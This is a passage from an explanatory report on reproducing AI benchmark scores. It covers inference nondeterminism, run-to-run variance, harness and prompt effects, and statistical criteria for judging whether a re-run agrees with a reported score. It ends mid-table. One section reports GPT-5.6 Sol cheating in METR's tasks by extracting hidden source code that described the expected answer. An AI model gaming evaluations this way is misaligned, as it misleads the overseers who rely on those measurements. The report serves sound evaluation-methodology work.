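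The company's remedy is batch-invariant computation, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this method, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, about 60% longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the method to SGLang, software for running models.

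If a developer used this method and recorded its settings, a checker with the same weights, software and hardware could expect every token to match, but few checkers have all three. A different chip or software version can still change the result, and a checker who reaches the model through a public service can't choose how the server does the arithmetic.

### How much scores move

Researchers usually measure the spread in scores with the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between one run's score and the average of many runs.

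Yuan and colleagues tested four small open models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, one model's score had a standard deviation of 9 points across the set-ups when run in BF16, a common 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Using 32-bit numbers eliminated the variation but takes twice the memory and time. Storing the weights in 16 bits and calculating in 32 cut memory use by about a third compared with using 32 bits throughout. The experiments didn't include models with more than 70 billion parameters, so the effect on frontier models could be larger or smaller.

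Atil and colleagues found in 2024 that longer outputs were less consistent. This matters more for reasoning models, which can write thousands of tokens before they answer.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small models 20 times each, changing only the seed, the number that starts the random draw of tokens. They reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The upper figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs, because the standard deviation for 30 independent right-or-wrong answers can't be much above 9 points. In their later results, most standard deviations on AIME 2024 were between 3 and 7 points, or about one or two of its 30 problems. They recommend at least ten seeds for tests this small.

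Averaging several answers to each problem reduces the variation between runs, but scores can still differ by several points. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), one model's AIME 2024 score ranged from 42.9% to 47.5% across three seeds, even though each score was an average over eight answers per problem.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) is the largest of these experiments on agents. It tested three models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination.

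| Model and test | Questions | Temperature | What changed | Standard deviation | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 30 | 0 | GPUs and batch size | 9.2 points | Yuan and colleagues |
| Same model, MATH500 | 500 | 0 | GPUs and batch size | 1.0 | Yuan and colleagues |
| Same model, AIME 2024 | 30 | Above 0 | Seed | 6.3 | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
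| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 1 | Nothing | 1.0 | Bjarnason and colleagues |
| Qwen3-32B, SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 0 | Nothing | 1.8 | Bjarnason and colleagues |

Setting the temperature to zero didn't make the agents' scores any steadier. In one pair of runs at that setting, the model's text was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the agent looked in only one file and put its fix in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

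Lowering the temperature can also change what the test measures. DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at zero with the same harness. A checker should therefore use the developer's temperature, even if a lower one seems likely to give more repeatable results.

### Memory limits, failed requests and graders

An agent's score also depends on the computer it works on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested one model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with six different limits on memory and processing power. The model scored 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones.

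Under the strictest limits, 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure faults, mostly because the system shut down containers that briefly used too much memory. Tripling the limits cut this to 2.1% but hardly changed the score, because most of those attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the extra resources made the test easier by letting the agent use methods that had been impossible, such as installing large software packages.

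Anthropic also noticed that scores seemed to vary with the time of day, perhaps because busy servers respond more slowly, but it didn't measure the effect. A developer can avoid this by reserving machines for its tests, but that is harder for an outside checker to do. Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since adjusted the time, memory and processing power for each task in version 4.0, and they report fewer timeouts and errors.

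Unreliable services can also affect tests without agents. Epoch AI ran open models through several companies that host them and found rejected requests, answers cut off early and occasional timeouts. It counted these errors as wrong answers, which substantially lowered some hosts' scores. Agents that use the live web also face changing pages, and may even find the test questions there.

If a second model grades the answers, its verdicts can vary too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, found that the grader didn't reproduce its text even with a fixed seed. It advises anyone repeating the work to compare verdicts and overall rates against the stored outputs. A checker can measure the grader's own variance by having it grade the same stored answers several times.

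Scores on some tasks vary widely even when the starting environment is the same. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reports one case in which the same agent's score on the same task ranged from 0 to 0.679 out of 1, although every run began from an identical copy of the software.

### What a checker can remove and what it must average over

| Source of variation | Can the checker remove it? | What to do |
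| --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice of tokens | Not without changing the test | Average over repeated runs |
| Batch size | Only when running the weights on its own machines | Use batch-invariant computation, or average |
| GPU type and number format | Often, if the developer states them | Match the developer's |
| Memory and time limits | Yes | Match the developer's |
| Rejected requests and crashes | Mostly | Retry under the developer's rule |
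| Server speed and time of day | Only with reserved machines | Spread runs over several days |
| Live websites | Only with a saved copy | Use the copy, or record the date |
| Grading model | Partly | Use the same version; grade more than once |

Averaging repeated runs only helps with variation that is as likely to raise the score as to lower it. If the checker's containers have too little memory, averaging a hundred runs will give a precise score that is too low. A different prompt, harness or model snapshot can also cause a difference that averaging won't remove. The checker should therefore match the settings first and then repeat the test.

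### Question variance and answer variance

The 200 programming problems in the earlier example are a selection from all those the developer could have used. Another selection might have been easier, which is the source of question variance. Even with the same 200 problems, the model may solve one today and fail it tomorrow, which is the source of answer variance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how the two combine when a test has n questions and the model answers each one K times:

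variance of the score = (question variance + answer variance / K) / n

Question variance is the variance, across questions, of p, the model's chance of solving a particular question. Answer variance is the average of p(1 − p) across questions, and any question that the model always or never solves contributes zero to it.

In Miller's example, the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so question variance is 1/12 and answer variance is 1/6. For a 200-question test, that gives these standard deviations, in percentage points:

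| Answers per question (K) | From the choice of questions | From random answers | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.1 |

Repeating the questions reduces only the uncertainty in the score that comes from randomness in the model's answers. After the first few repeats, someone who wants to know how good the model is at programming in general gains little from further repeats and needs new questions instead.

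When a checker re-runs the same 200 questions, the choice of questions can't explain a difference between the two scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, says that answer variance alone is enough when only a specific set of questions matters. Wang advises against using it alone for most evaluations, where readers care about the underlying ability, but it suits a re-run of the same questions.

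A checker who used error bars calculated by Miller's method would be too lenient, because those error bars cover variance from the choice of questions as well as from the model's random answers. With ten answers per question, they would be based on a standard deviation of 2.2 points, when the random answers account for only 0.9.

Repeating only 50 of the 200 questions saves money but reintroduces question variance, since those 50 may be easier than the rest. The checker can avoid this by comparing the new results with the developer's results on the same 50.

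### What the developer would have to publish

The overall score isn't enough to work out the expected spread. Suppose two models each average 65% on the 200 problems. The first always solves 110 of them, never solves 50, and has an even chance on each of the other 40. The second has a 65% chance on every problem. The standard deviation from run to run is 1.6 points for the first model and 3.4 points for the second.

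If the developer publishes only the score, the checker can assume that the model is equally likely to solve every task, which gives the largest possible spread when the answers are independent. This may greatly overstate the spread for real models. For DeepSWE-preview, which averaged 31.4% on 500 tasks, it gives a spread of 2.1 points, twice what Bjarnason and colleagues measured.

A checker can roughly estimate how much a score varies from run to run using two runs with results for each question. The checker takes the share of questions on which the runs disagree, halves it to get the answer variance, divides by the number of questions and takes the square root. If two runs disagree on 20 of 200 questions, the share is 10%, the answer variance is 0.05, and the standard deviation of a single run's score is 1.6 percentage points. If the questions are secret, the developer can publish just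 the number of disagreements.

A published score is more precise when it averages more runs. According to Epoch AI, evaluators usually run GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, between 8 and 32 times and average the scores. If a single run has a standard deviation of 1.6 points, the average of 16 runs has a standard deviation of 0.4. A checker who runs the test only once will typically be off by about 1.6 points, however many runs the developer averaged.

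A developer that wanted checkers to know the expected spread would publish:

- the number of runs, the date and score of each, and whether the reported result is their average or the best of them
- the result of every attempt at every question, including failed requests and crashes, and how it counted those
- the temperature, limits on the length of answers, reasoning effort, number format, software and hardware
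- for agent tests, the time limit, the memory guaranteed to each container and the amount at which the system shuts it down
- the grading model's version and settings, with the stored answers.

The checker can also use the separate scores to test whether answers are independent. If the results for each question imply a standard deviation of 1.6 points but whole runs differ by 4 or 5, randomness in individual answers probably isn't the only cause. A slow server or a faulty grader may have affected many questions at once in some runs, and the dates can help the checker identify those runs.

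## How test software and prompts change scores

The same model snapshot can score tens of points higher in one harness than in another on identical tasks, even when scores are averaged over repeated runs. A checker therefore has to know which test software and prompts the developer used before drawing conclusions from a mismatch.

### One question's path through the harness

Suppose a question on the virology test from the earlier examples asks why a cell culture died and offers four possible explanations. The harness inserts the question into a template of instructions, whose wording can affect the model's answer. Epoch AI compared four public implementations of GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, and found that each used a different template. One tells the model to think step by step, one requires a final line in a fixed form, one does both, and one asks only for the letter of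 the answer. The implementations' default temperatures also differ, ranging from 0 to 1.

The template can also include worked examples, which are similar questions with their correct answers. These show the model what an answer should look like, so it may score higher with five examples than with none. The answer format also affects scores. A model that knows nothing about cell cultures will get about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing, but almost none if it has to write its own answer. Anthropic has warned that even the order of the options can change results, as Caroline Ryan reported in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

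The developer also sets the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model writes before it answers, and a limit on the total length. If the model reaches the limit before it answers, the harness usually counts the question as wrong. The open model gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens to run GPQA Diamond properly, but Epoch AI found that some companies hosting the model allow fewer. At another host, the model performed the same at all three effort levels because an intermediary service didn't pass the setting on correctly.

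If a test lets the model search scientific papers, the harness determines which tools the model has and what happens when a search fails. More tools aren't always better. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to two raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. Long searches can produce more text than the model can process at once, so the harness has to discard or summarise some of it, which engineers call context management. A time limit can end the attempt before the model finishes.

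After the model responds, a script has to find the answer in the response. A script that looks for "Answer: B" will mark "The best explanation is B" as wrong. If the model has to write its own explanation, a person or a second model grades it, and a strict grader may reject what a lenient one accepts. The number of attempts can matter even more, because a model with a 30% chance of success on each attempt has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

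Finally, the score depends on how the evaluator counts refusals and cheating. Suppose the model answers 88 of the 200 virology questions correctly and refuses 30. The score is 44% if refusals count as wrong answers, which is below the developer's threshold of 50%, but 52% (88 of 170) if they are left out. OpenAI recommends reporting whether refusals affected a result and how many answers they affected.

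### How much wording still matters

In 2023 the AI company Hugging Face found that three implementations of one benchmark gave the same model different scores. Sclar and colleagues found that prompt formatting alone, such as capital letters, spaces and separators, could also change scores. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that this variation reached 76 points on some tasks.

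That was an extreme case, and recent averages are much lower. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell from the original wording to the worst variant of each kind.

| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | Llama 3.1 8B |
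| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typos, odd spacing and other changes to words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added material, such as a persona or an emotional phrase | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

These figures probably overstate the effect on a re-run. They describe the worst variant of each kind, and each variant was run only once, so some of the drop may be chance. Two competent evaluators' prompts are also unlikely to differ in typos. Differences in layout and phrasing are more likely, and those lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by less than two points. Small changes can still reverse a close comparison. Among six open models, a single kind of change altered the ranking in 63% of cases.

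Part of the apparent sensitivity to prompts may come from the scripts that extract answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) compared these scripts with a second model judging the answers. When the model judged, scores varied less between prompts and average accuracy rose, which suggests that the scripts had been rejecting correct answers. Extraction probably isn't the whole explanation, though. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that most models lost accuracy when researchers paraphrased the questions, which shouldn't make the answers harder to extract.

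With current reasoning models and simple questions, the prompt seems to matter little. Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond and got average scores from 74% to 80%. Chance alone could produce that spread on so few questions. A checker who finds a 15-point gap on such a test should look for other causes before attributing it to the prompt's wording. A checker who doesn't know the developer's prompt can try several reasonable ones and report the range of scores. *The Wording Effect* (2026) criticises earlier robustness studies for not providing such a range.

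### Harnesses for agents

The harness usually matters more when a model works through many steps. Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points, and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15.

Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, the harness often matters more than the choice between models of similar ability. On SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in one shared harness. Claude Opus 4.5 had the top score, but it reached 55.4% in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code. That 9.5-point increase is about twice the gap between the best and worst of the six models in the shared harness.

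Their examples are mostly large effects from public leaderboards, but other studies have found smaller ones. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three models on long AI research tasks, each in three harness set-ups. The models' best scores barely changed and their ranking stayed the same, although their average scores moved somewhat more. *BankerToolBench* (2026) found that the harness had a modest effect on the quality of investment-banking work but a substantial effect on how long it took. Token use can differ greatly even when scores are close. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in one harness and 57.8% in another, with a 65-fold difference in input tokens.

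*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that changing the harness can change which tasks a model solves without improving its overall score. A checker who uses a different harness might therefore match the developer's total but get different results on many individual tasks, even if neither made a mistake.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. Its creator, the ARC Prize foundation, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, on the day OpenAI launched the model in September 2026 (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

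The lower score comes from the Standard harness, which has the same minimal interface for every model. The model carries forward only the notes it saves. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations (compaction).

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Adapter cost (rounded) |
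| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two published scores also come from different effort levels, but that explains very little of the gap. A checker who matched OpenAI's effort setting but used the wrong harness would still be off by 36 to 80 points. Across effort levels, scores vary by 45 points in the Standard harness but by only three in the adapter.

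OpenAI had already argued that the Standard harness lowered its models' scores. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI says its settings match how its models work in its products.

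ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a fair way to compare providers, and believes an artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It now reports both scores, clearly labeled.

Each score follows from its stated method, so neither is a misreport. However, many reports mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness, Standard. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that the outlet made this comparison itself and gives the correct one as 62.7% against 7.8%. A checker could re-run the evaluations, confirm both the 99.9% and the 7.8%, and miss that the comparison was wrong.

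Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that five figures had also changed after publication, according to The Next Web. Astra's reported hallucination rate, for example, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the snapshot, harness and run. A checker should save a dated copy of each reported result before re-running the evaluation, because the published number may change.

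### Three estimates from the same runs

How evaluators count cheating can change a result after the model has finished every task. In June 2026, METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test or used a forbidden strategy. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

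| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The middle estimate is so uncertain because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

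If a developer published only one such figure, a checker who counted cheating differently could get a result more than 20 times higher or lower from the same transcripts. So the developer needs to share its verdict on each suspicious attempt as well as its general rule. METR believes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, which further complicates a re-run.

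### Which harness a checker should use

If a developer reports that its model scored 44% with a particular method, the checker should use the developer's own test software, or harness. Otherwise, the developer could attribute a mismatch to the different software. But a fault in the developer's harness would affect both the original run and the re-run, and a high score might partly reflect how well the developer had tuned the harness to the benchmark. Epoch AI warns that this kind of tuning can happen when evaluators customise a harness for each model.

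A common harness is better for checking a claim that one model is better than another. METR takes this approach when estimating time horizons, using the same tasks and scoring and a small set of harnesses for each batch of estimates. It also retested models when it moved to new evaluation software, which OpenAI notes with approval.

No shared harness is neutral, however. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) found that the best harness for Claude, GPT, GLM and DeepSeek models varied by benchmark. Zhang and colleagues therefore accept either a single disclosed harness or a grid in which every model runs in every harness. The grid shows whether the models' ranking depends on the harness, but testing two models in three harnesses takes six runs instead of two.

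If a developer claims that a model is too weak to be dangerous, the checker should use the strongest harness it can find or build, since a malicious user won't keep to the developer's settings. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation a measurement failure when the claim is about capability. The company also reports that GPT-5.5 did better in its simulated network attacks when the harness used compaction.

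| Claim | Suitable harness | What an unfavourable result would suggest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model scored 44% with this method | The developer's | A misreport, or a difference the checker failed to match |
| The new model beats its rival | A common one, or several for both models | The advantage depends on the harness |
| The model is below a danger threshold | The strongest available | The developer's test underestimated the model |
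| The safeguards withstand expert attackers | One built for the strongest plausible attack | The developer tested weaker attacks |

When a result matters to safety, a checker should start with the developer's harness and then change one part at a time. Suppose a developer reports a virology score of 44% and concludes that its model is below the 50% threshold. The checker gets 45% in the developer's harness, then 60% after adding compaction and a literature search. The published score was accurate, but the conclusion was wrong. If the checker had used only the stronger harness, it couldn't have told whether the developer had misreported the score.

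OpenAI's argument for retained reasoning and compaction applies to games and dangerous-capability tests alike, even though high scores are less welcome in the latter. A checker should ask whether the developer used the same features in both kinds of test. A developer that used compaction for an advertised score should have a good reason for leaving it out of its cyber and biology tests.

### Shared software and reporting standards

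Shared software removes many accidental differences. Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI, gives evaluators common tools for running models and scoring their answers, and the Inspect Evals collection is built on it. The collection's volunteers investigate any score that differs from the published result by more than 5%. They don't tailor prompts to individual models. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prompt may suit some models better than others, and they warn that a widely used framework can spread its own errors.

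A developer can also release its settings and the container in which the agent worked, but the container can't include a closed model or features that run on the company's servers. The choice of interface to those servers can change scores a lot. Epoch AI cites the developer MiniMax, which reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark between its own interface and a standard one.

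Written standards can specify details that test software leaves open. OpenAI's May 2026 playbook asks outside evaluators to state which claim they are testing, the exact system, its tools and safeguards, the budget, how they elicited the result, and how they checked for cheating and other distortions. The playbook is only advice, and it allows omissions for security and confidentiality. Since then, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford have criticized OpenAI's own reporting. According to The Next Web, they found "barely any details about the evaluation" behind an internal hallucination benchmark in Astra's system card, which didn't give the number of test items.

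In November, Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) gave advice on designing, running and reporting tests of whether a model's responses cause or contribute to harm. Ryan reports that Anthropic recommends checking grading models against human experts and documenting test configurations so that others can reproduce the results.

Another of Anthropic's recommendations would make tests more realistic but harder to repeat. Business Standard describes tests in which a second model plays the user and adapts to each reply, and a conversation fails if any reply is inappropriate. To repeat such a test, a checker would need to know the second model's version, its instructions and the number of turns. If each reply had an independent 2% chance of being inappropriate, about 10% of five-turn conversations would fail, compared with 18% of ten-turn conversations.

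### How often published results include enough detail

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) describe a public tool they built that combines more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models from many sources and marks missing information. For each combination of model, benchmark and measure, they checked whether a few basic settings were reported. These were the temperature and token limit and, for agent tests, also the harness, evaluation plan and limits. At least one of these settings was missing in 96.5% of combinations. The temperature was missing in 93.9%, and the evaluation plan and limits were missing for every agent test.

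For 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both developers and third parties, third parties supplied an average of 16.6% of the basic settings and developers supplied none. The database may have missed some information, so the true figures could be higher. But the tool doesn't cover the seed or hardware, so even a result with every basic setting may be hard to repeat.

In 94 of the 181 cases in the database where several organisations reported the same measure for the same model, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold. The organisations may have used different set-ups, and the threshold takes no account of chance, so these differences are not necessarily misreports. Without the missing settings, a reader can't tell which explanation applies.

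## Deciding whether a re-run agrees with the reported score

Suppose a developer reports that its model scored about 70% on a test of 198 science questions. A checker re-runs the test with the same model snapshot and settings and gets 64.6%, about 11 fewer correct answers. The checker has to work out how large a gap chance could produce before deciding whether this gap is a mismatch.

### Measuring the gap in standard errors

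The standard error is the typical amount by which chance moves a result, such as a score or the gap between two scores. If two scores differ only by chance, the gap between them exceeds 1.96 standard errors 5% of the time. Researchers usually call a gap that large statistically significant.

The usual standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of questions. This formula treats the questions as a random sample from a larger pool. It gives a standard error of 3.3 points for the reported score and 3.4 for the re-run. Squaring these, adding them and taking the square root gives a standard error of 4.7 points for the gap between the scores, so a gap of 5.4 points is only 1.15 standard errors.

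That calculation is too lenient here, because only answer variance counts when both sides use the same questions. Suppose the answer variance is 0.08. With K<sub>d</sub> runs by the developer and K<sub>c</sub> by the checker, the standard error of the gap is:

√((0.08/K<sub>d</sub> + 0.08/K<sub>c</sub>) / 198)

| How the checker treats the scores | Standard error of the gap | Gap of 5.4 points, in standard errors | Chance of a gap this large if nothing is wrong |
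| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent samples of questions | 4.7 points | 1.15 | 25% |
| Same questions, one run each | 2.8 | 1.9 | 6% |
| Same questions, average of four runs each | 1.4 | 3.8 | About 1 in 7,000 |

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the same distinction in a statistical report from February 2026. NIST's summary of the report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, separates benchmark accuracy (a model's performance on the questions in the test) from generalized accuracy (its performance on all similar questions). A re-run of the same questions measures benchmark accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, which also has 198 questions, the usual error bars were much wider than necessary for benchmark accuracy.

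NIST also released draft guidance on running and reporting benchmarks in January and, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, invited comments on it until 31 March. Neither announcement gives a rule for deciding whether two scores agree.

If the developer's questions were secret and the checker drew others from the same source, the wider error bars would be right. They might be too narrow if the questions came in related groups, such as several questions about the same passage. Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error on one reading test.

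### Why the obvious rules fail

If a re-run had to match the reported score exactly, almost every honest developer would fail. In the example, two runs of the same model have about a 7% chance of giving the same number of correct answers.

Many readers instead check whether the two scores' 95% confidence intervals overlap. Each interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of its score. Two equally wide intervals stop overlapping only when the gap between the scores reaches 2.8 times its own standard error, which happens by chance about 0.6% of the time. The overlap rule therefore misses many real differences. With one run each, the intervals in the example are 66.1–73.9% and 60.7–68.5%, which overlap by 2.4 points even though the gap is close to significant.

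Checking whether the re-run falls inside the developer's interval has the opposite fault of being too strict, because it ignores the re-run's own variation. An equally precise re-run of an honest result would fall outside the interval 17% of the time. The 64.6% in the example falls outside it.

The lack of a significant difference between two scores also doesn't show that they agree, because the smaller the re-run, the larger the difference it can miss. If the checker repeated only 20 of the 198 questions, once each, a gap of 17 points on those questions would not be significant. Science has a similar problem with the common practice of asking whether an original study and its replication both found a significant effect. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) notes that the answer depends on the statistical power of both studies, which is their chance of detecting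 an effect of a given size.

Epoch AI used the no-significant-difference rule to compare published GPQA Diamond scores for eight leading models with its own results. None differed significantly, and the largest gap was 2.8 points. Epoch AI concluded that systematic over-estimation was rare. Its standard errors ranged from 2.0 to 3.2 points, so the test could flag only gaps larger than about 4 to 6 points. The small gaps are therefore better evidence for its conclusion than the lack of significant differences.

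### Prediction intervals

A prediction interval is the range in which a re-run should fall if nothing is wrong:

reported score ± 1.96 × √(SE<sub>d</sub>² + SE<sub>c</sub>²)

SE<sub>d</sub> and SE<sub>c</sub> are the standard errors of the developer's score and the checker's. Unlike a confidence interval, this interval allows for variation in both the original and the repeat, a distinction Leek and Patil (2015) make in *A glass half full interpretation of the replicability of psychological science*. The checker can calculate the interval before the re-run. *Prediction Interval* (Spence and Stanley, 2016) provides methods for studies of unequal size, which are useful because the checker and the developer will often run a test different numbers of times.

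With one run each, the prediction interval in the example is 64.4–75.6%, so the re-run score falls just inside it. With four runs each, the interval is 67.2–72.8%, and the re-run score falls well outside it.

This criterion can change the conclusion about a whole field. News reports of a large project to repeat psychology studies said that only 36% of the original results replicated. In *What Should Researchers Expect When They Replicate Studies?*, Patil, Peng and Leek (2016) calculated that 77% of the replications fell inside the 95% prediction interval.

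The figure is higher partly because the criterion is easy to meet. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* points out that the more uncertain an original finding is, the harder it is for a replication to contradict it. If a developer ran a 30-question test once, with the same answer variance as in the example, the prediction interval would be at least ±10 points, however often the checker repeated the test.

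### Paired tests and detection power

Miller recommends comparing results question by question. The checker subtracts the developer's result on each question from the re-run's result, then divides the average difference by its standard error:

z = average difference / √(variance of the differences / n)

When the developer's run and the re-run each produce one right-or-wrong answer per question, their scores differ only because of questions on which the runs disagree. Suppose the model answered 22 questions correctly only in the developer's run and 11 correctly only in the re-run. Then z is approximately (11 − 22)/√33, or −1.9. This agrees with the earlier calculation without requiring the checker to assume an answer variance, but the developer has to share its result on every question.

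Miller also gives a formula for the smallest gap that a test can reliably detect. When both sides test the same model on the same questions, it reduces to:

smallest detectable gap = 2.8 × √((σ²/K<sub>d</sub> + σ²/K<sub>c</sub>) / n)

Here σ² is the answer variance, and 2.8 corresponds to an 80% chance of detection with a 5% chance of a false alarm. In the example, one run each can reliably detect a gap of 8.0 points, four runs each 4.0 points, and ten runs each 2.5 points. If the developer ran the test only once, even unlimited re-runs can't reliably detect a gap smaller than 5.6 points.

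A re-run's detection power is the probability that it flags a misreport of a given size. If the developer had inflated its score by exactly 5.4 points, one run each would have flagged it only 48% of the time, compared with 97% for four runs each.

### The normalised error used by laboratories

Organisations that compare measurements from different laboratories have to settle the same question. Eurachem, a European network for analytical chemistry, explains that they divide the difference between a laboratory's result and the assigned value by a normalising factor. In ISO 13528, ISO (2022), the international standards body, includes a version called the E<sub>n</sub> score, or normalised error:

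E<sub>n</sub> = (x − X) / √(U<sub>x</sub>² + U<sub>X</sub>²)

Here x is the laboratory's result, X is the reference value, and each U is an expanded uncertainty, normally two standard errors. According to GCMTS's calibration help page *What is a normalized error*, the two results disagree if E<sub>n</sub> is above 1 or below −1. In the example, E<sub>n</sub> is −0.95 with one run each, which counts as agreement, and −1.9 with four runs each, which counts as disagreement.

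If each U covers only random variation, this is nearly the same test as the prediction interval. Its advantage is that a checker can add other sources of uncertainty. Suppose the developer didn't publish its prompt, and the scores from several reasonable prompts have a standard deviation of 2 points. With four runs each, adding that to the checker's uncertainty changes E<sub>n</sub> from −1.9 to −1.1, so the disagreement is much less clear. However, either side could avoid a mismatch by overstating its uncertainty. ISO 13528 has a separate clause on evaluating participants' stated uncertainties.

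### Equivalence tests

The prediction interval answers whether two results are statistically consistent, as *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* puts it. A checker also needs to know whether they are close enough for the decision that rests on them. An equivalence test starts from a tolerance that the checker fixed before the re-run, based on materiality. The checker may conclude that the scores agree only if the whole of this interval lies within the tolerance:

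gap ± 1.645 × standard error of the gap

The multiplier is 1.645 because the checker makes a 5% test at each end. With a tolerance of 3 points, one run each gives an interval from −10.1 to −0.7. The checker can't conclude that the scores agree, nor that they differ by more than the tolerance, because a true gap of 1 or 2 points would also fit the data. Four runs each give an interval from −7.7 to −3.1, which is just outside the tolerance.

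An equivalence test gives a checker no reason to keep the re-run small, because a small re-run produces an interval too wide to show agreement. The test requires much more computing, however. If the true gap were zero, each side would need about eight runs for an 80% chance of showing agreement within 3 points.

### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor compares how well two explanations predict the data. To compare "no true gap" with "some true gap", the checker has to state how large gaps tend to be when something is wrong. Let g be the observed gap, σ its standard error, and s the typical size of a real gap. If real gaps are equally likely in either direction, the formula in *Replication of "null results"* (2023) becomes:

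BF = √(1 + s²/σ²) × exp(−½ [g²/σ² − g²/(σ² + s²)])

Values above 1 favour agreement, and values below 1 favour a difference. By convention, odds of 3 to 1 count as substantial evidence and 10 to 1 as strong evidence. If s is 5 points, the example gives odds of 1.9 to 1 in favour of a difference with one run each, and more than 200 to 1 with four runs each. Since the choice of s is a judgement, the checker should try other values. With one run each, setting s to 2 or 10 points gives odds of about 1.5 to 1, so the evidence remains weak.

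A Bayes factor can also distinguish evidence of agreement from a lack of evidence. If the observed gap had been zero, one run each would have given odds of only 2 to 1 in favour of agreement, and four runs each would have given 3.7 to 1.

| Criterion | One run each | Four runs each | What the developer must supply |
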